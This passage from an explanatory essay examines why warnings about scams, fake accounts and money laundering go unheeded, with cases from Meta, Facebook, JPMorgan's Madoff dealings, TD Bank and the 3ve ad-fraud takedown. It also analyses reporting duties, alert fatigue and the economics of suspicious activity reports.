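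The strongest economic argument against the incentive account is that even a greedy company should protect its customers' trust. Rob Leathern, who once led Meta's advertising integrity work, told Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic*, that distrust makes advertising less effective for every advertiser. Stone likewise said that neither users nor legitimate advertisers want scams. The damage from distrust is real, but it builds slowly and is hard to attribute to any one decision, while a scam ad brings in money immediately. Meta's revenue grew by about 22% in 2025, so any loss of trust had not yet stopped its growth. Ticketmaster's customers are even less able to leave, because a fan who wants to see a particular band must usually buy from whichever company sells the venue's tickets.

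Indicator suggests making platforms give up the money they earn from scam ads. In the opening example, the platform would make $850 by acting and risk losing the $1,000 by waiting. Acting would earn more on average if the chance of someone later identifying the ad as a scam were above 15%. But the platform is often best placed to identify scams, and the rule would penalise it for looking back at old ads, so outsiders such as banks and police would need to identify some of them.

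Taiwan provides the best test of these explanations. In 2024 its regulators told Meta to verify every advertiser or pay $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit there, and the company rushed to comply. Its software then showed the ads blocked in Taiwan more often in other countries, which recovered much of the lost revenue. Staff recognised that the harm would move with the ads. Meta faced the same scammers with the same technology in Taiwan and elsewhere, but only Taiwan's fines had made the ads cost the company more than they earned.

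## Where do warnings get lost between the people who see abuse and those who can stop it?

Fees and fines cannot explain every neglected warning. In 2018 Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook, found a network of fake accounts and Pages praising the president of Honduras. Facebook took eleven and a half months to remove it, although its operators had spent little more than $23,000 on ads and Zhang later said she doubted her managers had considered its effect on user activity.

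### Fake supporters in Honduras and Azerbaijan

Zhang's team dealt with fake engagement, such as bought likes, and most of it was commercial spam. She told a British parliamentary committee that political cases technically fell within her job but nobody expected her to work on them, so she did it in her spare time (transcript in Hendrix, 2021, *Facebook whistleblower Sophie Zhang testifies to UK Parliament*). Facebook fired her in 2020, and on her last day she posted a 7,800-word memo about her findings to an internal forum, according to Ortutay (2021), *Facebook whistleblower*.

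The operators in Honduras exploited the fact that Facebook allows each person only one personal account but many Pages, which are public profiles meant for businesses, organisations and celebrities. They gave Pages false names and stock photographs to make them look like ordinary people, and used them to comment. Facebook eventually removed 181 accounts and 1,488 Pages, about eight Pages per account, so a check that counted only fake accounts would have missed most of the apparent crowd. Gleicher (2019) announced the removal in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Thailand, Russia, Ukraine and Honduras* and linked some of the activity to people who managed social media for the Honduran government.

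Nine of the eleven and a half months passed before Facebook began to investigate. Zhang had taken the case as high as Guy Rosen, the vice president in charge of integrity. She said everyone agreed the situation was terrible, but they did not agree on what to do or how much priority to give it. According to her memo, the operators were back two weeks after the removal.

In Azerbaijan, she found the ruling party using thousands of fake Pages and accounts to harass the opposition. Facebook began investigating a year after she reported it, and removed the network in October 2020, a few weeks after the press published parts of her memo. Facebook linked 589 accounts, 7,665 Pages and 437 Instagram accounts to the party's youth union. Those Pages made up 96% of all the Pages removed that month, going by the total in Facebook's *October 2020 CIB Report* (2020). The comments appeared in what looked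 like regular weekday shifts, according to a Facebook statement quoted by Public Radio of Armenia. Genuine supporters would also have posted in the evenings and at weekends.

Global Voices' *How Azerbaijan's government abused Facebook's loopholes* (2021) summarises a *Guardian* investigation, which found that Facebook gave priority to cases that drew international media attention or involved the United States and its adversaries. Size evidently did not decide which cases came first. In the same week as the Honduran removal, Facebook took down a network in Thailand that had just 12 accounts and ten Pages and was linked to a journal funded by the Russian government. Facebook did not disclose how long the Thai case had waited, so the comparison shows only that a small network could get attention.

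Zhang also said that it was often harder to get fake accounts removed when they were directly tied to a politician. The people at Facebook who decided how to enforce the rules were also responsible for maintaining good relations with governments. She guessed that the delay in Honduras was mainly due to a lack of staff time, with politics perhaps playing some part.

Facebook rejected Zhang's account of its priorities and said it had removed more than 100 such networks around the world. It credited both removals to internal investigations, which is accurate because Zhang was an employee, but it didn't mention the delay before the removals.

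A company with billions of users has to rank its cases, but a low rank can amount to a refusal. Suppose a team can finish ten investigations a month, and every month ten new cases arrive with more press attention than an older one. The older case will always rank eleventh, so the team will never investigate it, even if every manager agrees that it is terrible.

### What JPMorgan knew about Madoff

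Several offices at JPMorgan had doubts about Bernard Madoff, but a different office handled his money. JPMorgan and its predecessors held the main account of his Ponzi scheme from 1986 until his arrest in December 2008. The bank admitted the facts in a settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice, *JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A* (2014).

| When | Who at the bank | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
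| 1998 | A fund manager considering an investment with Madoff | Returns "possibly too good to be true" | Advised against looking any further |
| January 2007 | Anti-money-laundering investigators | $757.2 million arriving in one day, 27 times the recent daily average | Could not open the client file, looked at Madoff's website and closed the alert |
| June 2007 | The investment bank's chief risk officer | A colleague's report of speculation about a Ponzi scheme | Capped the bank's possible loss at $250 million, when traders wanted more than $1 billion |
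| Until early 2008 | The banker responsible for Madoff as a client | An account that he thought held tens of millions and paid for things like rent | Approved the client again each year, because nobody had told him anything bad |
| October 2008 | An analyst in London | No proof that Madoff's assets existed | Wrote a memo that led to a report to the British authorities |

The account supposedly used to pay the rent held as much as $5.6 billion. The banker could have learned this from the investigators, and the investigators could have learned about the risk officer's doubts, but no one with suspicions told the anti-money-laundering staff in the United States.

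A JPMorgan officer in London filed the British report on 29 October 2008, writing that Madoff's returns appeared too good to be true. He telephoned his American counterpart but did not reach him, and tried nobody else on the American anti-money-laundering staff. JPMorgan had no formal procedure for sharing suspicions between regions.

A senior compliance officer in the United States did receive the London memo. He discussed it with colleagues in a hallway, and one of them went and found two articles from 2001 that questioned Madoff's returns. The officer found their age reassuring, because he assumed that regulators would have looked into such old doubts already. (The SEC had looked, and had accepted Madoff's own answers.)

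In November a colleague in London asked by email what other business JPMorgan did with Madoff. The person who replied wrote that there might be a lot of it in America, and copied in the same compliance officer "to keep him apprised". Nobody looked into it. None of these messages made anyone responsible for examining the account. A person who receives a copy of a warning can reasonably assume that another recipient is dealing with it, and that assumption feels safer when more people receive the warning.

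The suspicions did much more to protect JPMorgan's own money. That autumn the bank withdrew about $288 million, nearly 80% of what it had invested in funds that passed money to Madoff. It lost about $40 million when he was arrested, instead of about $250 million. The chief risk officer had a duty to prevent such losses and the power to refuse a trade, so a rumour over lunch was enough to make him ask questions. In the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the case, federal prosecutor Preet Bharara said the bank had "connected the dots when it mattered to its own profit".

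Meanwhile, the balance of Madoff's account fell from about $3 billion on the day of the British report to about $550 million five business days later. Most of the withdrawn money went to investors who got out early, so it was no longer available to share among all the victims. An American report would not by itself have stopped the withdrawals, but it would have required somebody to look at the account.

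JPMorgan paid $1.7 billion under the settlement, and the Treasury's financial crimes office fined it another $461 million, according to FinCEN's *JPMorgan Admits Violation of the Bank Secrecy Act for Failed Madoff Oversight* (2014). Better Markets' *JPMorgan strikes deal over Madoff* reports that the bank said it did not believe any employee had knowingly helped Madoff. That may well be true. The suspicions were in London and the account was in New York, so the bank could serve a fraudster for years without any one employee knowing enough to be sure of the fraud.

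### Reports from outside

Outsiders who report abuse to a platform cannot follow up in person, as employees can. Researchers also have difficulty studying how platforms treat such reports, because usually nobody can prove that the reported accounts were fake. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga gets around this by buying fake engagement for its own posts.

For the latest round of *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) published 126 non-political posts from 28 accounts on seven platforms between September and November 2025. They ordered likes, comments, shares, views and followers from commercial sellers, and identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered them. Four weeks later, they counted how much of the engagement was still online. After five weeks, they checked which fake accounts still existed, reported a sample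 to the platforms, and checked again five days later.

| Platform | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the authors give both) |

The platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts on average, compared with 13% in 2024. This is the average of the seven removal rates, not the share of all 30,011 accounts. But deleting an account does not necessarily remove the fake engagement it produced. VKontakte, a Russian network, removed nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place. Manipulation also remained cheap, with €10 buying about 156,000 fake views on X.

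Reporting the accounts achieved less, as no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days. Facebook removed the largest share, while X removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. Those two had already removed most of the fakes themselves, so the accounts left to report were probably the ones their software was least able to recognise. That would help explain the low figures, but outside reports should be most useful for these accounts, because reports can identify fakes that the software missed. The results have improved since the 2019 experiment, when NATO StratCom COE found more than 95% of the reported accounts still active three weeks later.

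It mattered who received the report. The researchers contacted the platforms at the end of the experiment, and only TikTok agreed to talk. After they gave it a sample of the manipulated posts, the fake activity on those posts disappeared, but it stayed on the posts they had not shared. TikTok could evidently remove this kind of activity once the right people knew about it, but it apparently did not use the examples to find the rest.

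Ordinary users have no such contact. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports, according to internal documents described in the Reuters articles on the Pulitzer Prizes website. The company hoped to reduce this to no more than 75%, which would still have meant dropping up to 75,000 valid reports a week. Removing these fraudsters would not have lost Meta advertising fees, because they were sending messages rather than buying ads.

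In one of the Reuters cases, somebody took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Canadian air force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam to her friends. She reported it several times and asked her friends to do the same. She estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports, but for over a month nothing happened. A former army colleague lost C$40,000, and by the time Meta took the account offline, at least four others had lost money too. Meta declined to comment on the case.

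The number of reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the people who sent them were responding to the same request, and harassers can organise 100 false reports against an innocent person. But a reviewer can check even one report of a stolen account. In this case, the reviewer could have looked for a recent change of password or device, and contacted the recruiter at the email address she had used before the takeover.

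### Why people stop responding to alerts

Some valid warnings fail because they arrive among too many useless ones. People tend to respond less to warnings after receiving many of them, which is called alert fatigue. In the earlier example of a service with one bot among 10,000 accounts, the twenty-hour rule raised about 300 false alarms for each bot it caught. A reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99.7% of the time and would get little feedback about the bots they missed.

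Medical researchers have studied this more carefully than most platforms have. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, analysed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to drug alerts and reminders from their software over three and a half years. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during the same visit, and also less likely when a larger share of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But seeing more patients made no measurable difference, and responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

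These results suggest that the clinicians struggled to pick out the useful alerts when many arrived together, and were not simply overworked or bored with a familiar message. If fraud reviewers behave similarly, hiring more of them will help less than removing duplicates. For instance, software could combine the 100 reports about the Canadian recruiter into one case that shows how many there were and what each one added. This is only a plausible guess, because the study was observational and a clinician with a patient in the room works under different pressures from a reviewer with a queue.

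Missed warnings are also too easily blamed on alert fatigue. JPMorgan's software raised only two alerts about Madoff's account during the period the settlement covers, in January 2007 and July 2008. Investigators opened both and tried to read the client file, but the system returned an error because the bank was behind schedule digitising its records. The investigators needed a file they could open and an instruction to wait until they had read it.

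### When each company has part of the evidence

The gap between companies is harder to close, because each may be right not to act on what it knows. Michael Smith, for example, could move his songs from one distributor to another. Suppose 1% of musicians use bots, and three firms deal with the same musician. The streaming service sees accounts that play his songs around the clock, the distributor sees thousands of songs by artists nobody has heard of, and the card company sees dozens of cards in the names of supposed employees. Each clue is ten times more likely if the musician uses bots than if he doesn't.

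The odds of abuse start at 1 to 99. One clue raises them to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. That is too low for a ban, and each firm might reasonably leave the account open. If the firms pool their evidence, and the clues are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply:

(1 / 99) × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 / 99

The probability is now about 91%. With only two clues it would be about 50%, so one firm that stays silent can turn a strong case into an uncertain one.

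Independence here means that an innocent musician who triggers one clue is no more likely than other innocent musicians to trigger the next, and that the same is true among guilty musicians. To see how much this matters, suppose 100 of 10,000 musicians use bots. Each firm's check flags all 100 and 10% of the 9,900 innocent musicians.

| Relationship between the clues | Guilty musicians flagged by all three firms | Innocent musicians flagged by all three firms | Chance that a musician flagged by all three is guilty |
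|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 2% of innocent musicians trigger all three for one shared reason | 100 | 203 | 33% |
| Two firms copied the first firm's suspicion | 100 | 990 | 9% |

The shared reason might be a legitimate business that produces background music for shops. It would have a huge catalogue of obscure songs, customers who play them all day and a card for each employee. Only 198 of the innocent musicians run such a business, but that is enough to make an otherwise strong case weak.

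In the last row, the distributor and the card company have flagged the musician only because the streaming service warned them, so all three flags rest on the same piece of evidence but can be mistaken for independent agreement. That mistake gets worse if the streaming service later hears of the other two flags and treats them as confirmation of its own.

The same error can make a guilty person look innocent. In August 2007, a JPMorgan banker could not work out how a fund that invested with Madoff had earned its reported returns. He then took comfort from a second fund's nearly identical figures. But both funds had invested with Madoff, so the match showed only that he had given them similar figures.

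Banks also missed a chance to combine their evidence. In the 1990s Madoff and a wealthy client of JPMorgan's private bank sent tens of millions of dollars in a circle almost every day, partly through Madoff's account at another bank. Because banks credit a cheque before it clears, the transfers made Madoff's balance look larger and earned him interest on money he did not have. JPMorgan noticed, made the client repay the interest and let the transfers continue. In about 1996 the other bank decided that the transfers had no legitimate purpose, closed Madoff's account and filed a suspicious activity report naming both men. JPMorgan did not know about the report, although the other bank's staff say they told JPMorgan about the closure.

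Madoff moved all the transfers to JPMorgan, where they grew to about $6.8 billion in December 2001 alone. When firms don't share what they know, customers rejected by careful firms can end up concentrated at the least careful ones.

Sharing warnings can also harm innocent people, however. A musician whom one distributor wrongly bans can sign with another, but if all distributors use the same list, one company's mistake can end a career. The list will also look more reliable each time another firm copies a name onto it. A company that passes on a warning can reduce this danger by describing what it saw and where the information came from. If the warning says "Our logs show 23 hours of play on 12 May" rather than just "suspected fraudster", another firm can compare it with its own records and the musician can try to explain the activity.

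## Does a legal duty to report suspicions help?

Companies that each hold part of the evidence could send their suspicions to one authority. US banks have had to do this since 1996, by filing suspicious activity reports with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office. Police and other agencies search these reports. The duty gets banks to report suspicions even without proof, but it does much less to make the banks or the police act on them.

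### What a bank has to report, and when

The regulation *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR) requires a bank to report a transaction of $5,000 or more if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or that the customer is evading reporting rules. The bank must also report a payment that is unusual for that customer if it has examined the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

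This standard helps a reviewer who is suspicious but has no proof. The regulation gives no percentage, but "reason to suspect" is plainly far below the 95% certainty that Meta required for a ban. A low threshold makes sense because a confidential report usually harms an innocent customer much less than losing an account would. A customer's denial alone doesn't remove the duty to report, because the payment is still unexplained. A customer who says that $40,000 came from selling a boat has offered an explanation, which the bank can check by asking for the bill of sale.

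The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect, and it must call the police at once about a scheme that needs immediate attention. It therefore cannot wait indefinitely for better evidence. But the filing period doesn't begin while an alert is unread, so a backlog can still delay a report for months.

The safe harbour, which also covers voluntary reports, removes the threat that Wirecard used against its critics. It protects a bank for making the report and for not telling the customer about it, but not for closing the account, so reporting a customer carries less legal risk than dropping one.

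The ban on telling customers about a report keeps suspects from destroying evidence or changing methods, but innocent customers also cannot correct a report they don't know exists. Some banks were unsure how much they could say to customers. In September 2026, FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* clarified that banks may discuss the underlying facts, ask where money came from, and explain that they are closing an account over suspected fraud. A customer might guess from this that the bank has filed a report, but the bank breaks the rule only if it reveals the report itself.

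### Reporting a customer and keeping the account

The regulation does not require a bank to close the account or hold the money. The American Banker opinion article *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships* argues that for decades the reports "largely functioned as an end point", after which a bank could keep serving the customer.

Banks can reasonably treat reporting a suspicion and closing an account as separate decisions, because closing an account needs stronger evidence. But a bank that files a report can feel that it has acted, since it has met its legal duty and the police have the information. The money may then keep moving because the bank and the police each assume that the other is watching.

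Banks' reports on cannabis businesses show how routine reporting can become. In 2025 these businesses were legal in many US states but not under federal law, so banks had to report them. The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025) found that roughly 80% of the reports flagged nothing suspicious beyond the customer's involvement in the cannabis trade. In about 13%, the bank was ending its relationship with the customer.

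Until recently, many banks reviewed a customer again after reporting suspicious activity and sent another report if the activity continued, typically 120 days after the first. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) told them that the law requires no such separate review if their ordinary monitoring is good enough to catch continuing crime. John Hurley, a Treasury under secretary, defended letting banks drop a case without recording why, saying that time spent on such records was time "not spent protecting Americans", according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. The records do take time, but without them a bank cannot re-check the warnings it dropped.

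When a bank closes an account, the customer can move the same activity to another bank. Madoff moved his circular transfers to JPMorgan after another bank had reported him and closed his account. Banks can warn one another through a voluntary programme that protects them from lawsuits, but only about 65,500 of the reports filed in fiscal 2025, or 1.4%, mentioned it. In July 2026 two bank regulators urged banks to follow new guidance that widened the protection (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC, FDIC encourage banks to share data on fraud*).

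### How many reports does anybody use?

Banks and other firms filed 4.8 million reports in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is about 13,000 a day. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), an accounting firm's summary of FinCEN data, gives a total of 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, including 2.19 million from banks and credit unions. The two periods overlap by nine months, so the dates alone probably don't explain the difference.

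Nobody knows how many of the reports help to solve a crime. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), by the congressional auditors at GAO, found that police and other agencies mostly do not collect data on how they use the reports, so FinCEN cannot give banks full feedback on which ones were worth filing. The available figures come from two organisations with an interest in the answer. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 of its members for *Getting to Effectiveness*. FinCEN, which runs the system, publishes figures from the FBI and the tax agency's criminal investigators.

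| Who produced the figure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Policy Institute, 2017 data | Share of a bank's reports that led investigators to contact the bank | 4% at the median bank |
| FBI, published by FinCEN, fiscal 2025 | Reports naming people under investigation in five FBI programmes | About 20,100, or 0.4% of the year's reports |
| Tax investigators, published by FinCEN, fiscal 2025 | Share of new investigations that began with a suspicious activity report | About 10% |
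| FinCEN's survey of about 1,400 database users | Share who found the data valuable | 91% |

The 4% figure understates use, because investigators can read a report without contacting the bank. They and other users ran 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal 2025. The FBI figure leaves out every other agency and any report that becomes useful years later. The survey covers people who already use the database, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit how useful the results are.

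FinCEN also reports that 88.6% of new tax investigations had at least one bank filing about the main suspect, counting routine reports of large cash payments. Because this is a share of investigations rather than filings, it could be true even if investigators never looked at 99% of the filings.

Whether the reports are wasteful depends on how long they take to prepare as well as how often they are used. FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours per report and the Bank Policy Institute 21.41, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. If one report in 25 leads to an inquiry, banks spend about 50 hours per inquiry by FinCEN's estimate and 535 by the Bank Policy Institute's. Fifty hours seems reasonable for a lead on a drug cartel, but 535 is harder to justify if most of the inquiries come to nothing.

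### Why heavier fines can make reports less useful

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts explains how a duty to report can defeat its own purpose. His starting point is that the government fines banks for failing to report a launderer but not for reporting an innocent person, as one bank did with the former presidential candidate Bob Dole. A bank worried about fines will therefore report too much.

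In the model, a bank pays to check a customer's transaction, gets a high or low signal, and decides whether to report the transaction. Investigators see only whether the bank reported it, not how suspicious the bank was. They put more effort into transactions that are more likely to be laundering. If they catch a launderer whom the bank did not report, the government fines the bank.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a bank's 1,000 customers are launderers. The bank's check flags 90 of them and 90 of the 900 honest customers. If the bank reports only those 180 people, half of them are launderers, compared with ten of the 820 it doesn't report. Investigators might then look into 82% of the reported customers and 2% of the others, for a total of 164 investigations. If the bank reports everyone, investigators learn nothing from a report and have to choose whom to investigate at random,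 with the same 164 investigations.

| | Bank reports only high signals | Bank reports everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 180 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a reported customer is a launderer | 50% | 10% |
| Investigations | 164 | 164 |
| Launderers caught | 74 | 16 |

Whether the bank reports everyone depends on the fine. Take a customer with a low signal. The chance that this person is a launderer, β₀, is 10 in 820. The chance that investigators look into an unreported customer, I₀, is 2%. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 4,100 chance that the bank will have to pay the fine F. If a report costs c to file, the bank does better to report this unsuspicious customer when

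F > c / (β₀ × I₀)

If filing a report costs $100, the bank files once the fine exceeds $410,000. At a fine of $500,000, for instance, staying silent has an expected cost of $122.

The fine can also be too small to make checking customers worthwhile. Suppose checking a customer costs $18, and the bank files reports on 18% of customers, which adds an average of $18 per customer. Checking cuts the chance of a fine from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000, which justifies the combined cost of $36 only if the fine is at least $20,000. A fine between $20,000 and $410,000 therefore makes the bank check its customers and report only the likely launderers.

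The simplest remedy is to reduce fines above this range. Takáts also suggests charging banks a fee for each report, since every unnecessary report makes the others less informative. In the example, a $100 fee would double the highest safe fine to $820,000. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, so that they would lose nothing overall but would still have a reason to avoid unnecessary reports. His third suggestion is to promise a period without fines to banks with a good reporting record.

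Fines should fall, not rise, if laundering becomes more harmful, because investigators will already be looking harder at unreported customers, which makes a fine more likely. If they looked into 4% of those customers instead of 2%, the highest safe fine would drop to $205,000. Cheaper reporting can also make banks less selective about what they report. If software cut the cost of a report to $1, a bank would need to face a fine of at least $10,100 for checking to be worthwhile, but any fine above $4,100 would make it report everyone it checked. No fine would then produce selective reports, and only a fee on reporting could restore them.

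### Does the model describe real banks?

Takáts found American data that fit this account. FinCEN's fines for neglecting these reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks grew more than twice as fast in 2001–2004 as in 1997–2000. But federal money laundering prosecutions had peaked in 1999. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

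This evidence is suggestive at best. Federal investigators had other reasons to bring fewer laundering cases after the attacks of September 2001, and Takáts had to assume that the amount of laundering stayed about the same.

However, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after the authorities inspected them than before, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with the model, which predicts that pressure helps when banks are reporting too little. But it shows that more reports need not mean worse ones, so a regulator has to find out whether banks are reporting too little or too much before cutting fines.

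The model also treats a report as a yes-or-no signal. Real reports contain names, amounts and a written account, so an investigator can search for a suspect's name without being slowed by a million reports about other people. Excess reports do the most harm when someone has to read them in order.

US regulators are nevertheless moving in the direction Takáts proposed. FinCEN (2026) proposed in April that once a bank has properly set up an anti-money-laundering programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. In the proposal, FinCEN accepts that banks cannot catch every illegal payment, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). The Federal Reserve proposed a similar plan in July to concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures. These rules were still proposals in late October, according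 to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

Raising the $5,000 minimum is a cruder way to reduce the volume of reports. According to GAO, FinCEN calculated that doubling it would have cut banks' reports by 21% in 2018. But this would exempt smaller payments from reporting however suspicious they looked, and launderers could split their money to stay under the new limit.

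### TD Bank did not look

A duty to report suspicions does little if a bank avoids forming them. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme, according to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*.

TD Bank's software left 92% of the bank's transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*. The bank had deliberately excluded most cheques and all domestic transfers through the clearing system that handles wages and bills. It knew of the gaps but had hardly changed its monitoring since 2014.

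TD's senior executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which no department's budget was to grow from one year to the next. Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks Anti-Money Laundering* notes that this included the budget for catching launderers. The bank postponed or cancelled projects that would have closed gaps in its anti-laundering controls. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023, and some employees took bribes to open accounts for drug traffickers, according to Courthouse News. TD agreed to pay about $3 billion.

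In terms of Takáts's model, TD had decided that checking wasn't worth the expense. Lower fines would have given it even less reason to check. Penalties should be light for a bank that checked carefully but misjudged a customer, and heavy for one that chose not to check. The 2026 proposals could allow for this, since leaving 92% of transactions unmonitored is surely a systemic failure. But regulators would have to discover a gap like this sooner than they did at TD, where it lasted more than six years.

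### The CyberTipline

Online platforms have a similar duty for one kind of crime. US law requires them to report any child sexual abuse material they find to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes the reports to police. Unlike banks, platforms have no general duty to look for what they must report, so a platform that never scans its users' files can legally report almost nothing.

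Even so, NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023. The number fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC began letting platforms combine reports about the same widely shared image. The 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents. Encryption probably explains some of the remaining fall, because platforms have less to report when they cannot read messages.

A 2024 Stanford study by Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues drew on interviews with 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police forces and elsewhere. It found that the volume of reports overwhelmed officers, but that deciding which to investigate first was the bigger difficulty. A report that would lead officers to a man abusing a child could look identical to one that would lead them to somebody who had shared a tasteless meme. Estimates of the share of US reports that led to an arrest ranged from about 5% to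 8%.

Many reports lacked basic information, such as who had uploaded the file. Some platforms also failed to state whether an employee had looked at the image. If nobody at the company has opened the file, police may need a warrant to open it. A platform can therefore meet its legal duty with a report that leaves an officer with hours of extra work. Better-designed forms and more careful staff at the platforms would fix part of this problem without adding detectives.

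In May 2024 Congress extended how long platforms must preserve reported material from 90 days to a year. Police who reach a report after six months are now more likely to find the evidence still there, though the child may have been in danger that whole time.

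## When have early warnings led to effective action?

A referral is more useful to police when the company has already worked out how the abuse operates. In 2017 Google and the cybersecurity firm White Ops identified an advertising fraud they named 3ve, and Google (2018) says it referred the case to law enforcement. In November 2018 US prosecutors announced charges against eight people, and the fraud's traffic almost stopped.

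### Letting 3ve run

The people behind 3ve sold advertisers space on counterfeit websites and sent bots to view the ads. They had more than 10,000 fake sites and controlled up to 700,000 infected computers at a time. Bots in a single data centre are easy to spot because they share a few internet addresses, but many of these visits seemed to come from ordinary homes.

Google and White Ops first noticed 3ve while studying Methbot, a similar fraud that White Ops had exposed in 2016. At first, 3ve looked small and unremarkable. By 2017 it was producing at least 3 billion bid requests a day, according to Google and White Ops' *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018). Each request invites advertisers to bid for an ad space, but many never lead to a sale, so this number doesn't measure how much advertisers lost.

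Blocking 3ve's internet addresses was not enough, because its operators quickly found new ones and changed their software after each surge in traffic. Investigators couldn't run the malware at first, because it checked each computer for security tools before it did anything. Google and White Ops therefore secretly brought in 15 other large companies, along with security researchers. The group spent months mapping the operation while trying not to alert its operators. Meanwhile, Google and White Ops used countermeasures to protect their own customers.

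Police arrested one suspect in Malaysia in October 2018. US and foreign authorities then seized bank accounts and took over 23 web domains that the botnet used, according to Tripwire's *Eight Individuals Indicted for Perpetrating Digital Advertising Fraud*. The companies helped disable the rest, and bid requests fell almost to zero within 18 hours. Bulgaria and Estonia each arrested another suspect, and the other five remained at large. A US jury later convicted one of the three arrested suspects, Aleksandr Zhukov, over Methbot, and in 2021 a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

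While the investigators watched and waited, the fraud kept making money and the malware stayed on people's computers. The two frauds together earned at least $36 million from 2014, according to SC Magazine's *FBI swats down massive botnet-fueled ad fraud operation*. That is roughly $600,000 a month, and the figure was probably higher at 3ve's peak.

Whether waiting was right depends on how long the takedown stopped the fraud. Suppose a fraud takes $1 million a month, and blocking its addresses once a month stops it for a week each time, preventing about $250,000 of losses. A company that waits a year to gather evidence, without blocking, allows $3 million in losses it could have prevented. If the takedown then stops the fraud completely, it prevents $750,000 more a month than blocking would have, so the fraud must stay stopped for at least four months to make up for the wait. The traffic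 graph that Google and White Ops published covers only a few days and one of 3ve's three branches, so it doesn't show how long the takedown stopped the whole operation.

Advertisers could have avoided much of the harm without alerting anyone to the investigation. Many websites publish a list, called ads.txt, of the companies allowed to sell their ad space. In early 2018, about 80% of 3ve's bid requests came from sellers not on the relevant list. A buyer who checked the lists would have rejected those requests without deciding whether a visitor was a bot.

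### Cutting off spammers' banks

Stopping 3ve took a large coalition and arrests in three countries. Researchers who studied spam looked for an easier way to disrupt it. Many spammers worked on commission for affiliate programmes, businesses that supplied fake medicines, replica watches or pirated software and collected the payments. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis, Enright and colleagues (2011) analysed three months of spam, traced the websites and servers behind it, and made more than 100 purchases to see which banks received the money.

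Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reports that three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for 95% of the products advertised in spam. It also notes that spammers seldom changed banks because switching was expensive. A spammer can register a new web address in minutes, but needs a bank's agreement to accept cards.

The study identified a weak point but did not test the effect of attacking it, which trademark owners soon did. An owner could buy a fake product, see which bank took the payment and complain to a card network such as Visa, which could penalise a bank that kept serving the seller. The purchase showed what the seller was selling, so the bank didn't have to judge anybody's intentions.

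*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked the banking relationships of drug and software sellers over two years of such interventions. Microsoft's complaints began in November 2011, and 90% of the software programmes closed, according to slides by Savage (2013), one of the paper's co-authors. The effect on the more developed drug market was weaker but still significant. The targets were not chosen at random, so some programmes may have closed for other reasons.

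In Savage's figures, these businesses kept about 16% of revenue as profit. A seller that lost its bank and had to use a processor that charged an extra 17% of each sale would lose money.

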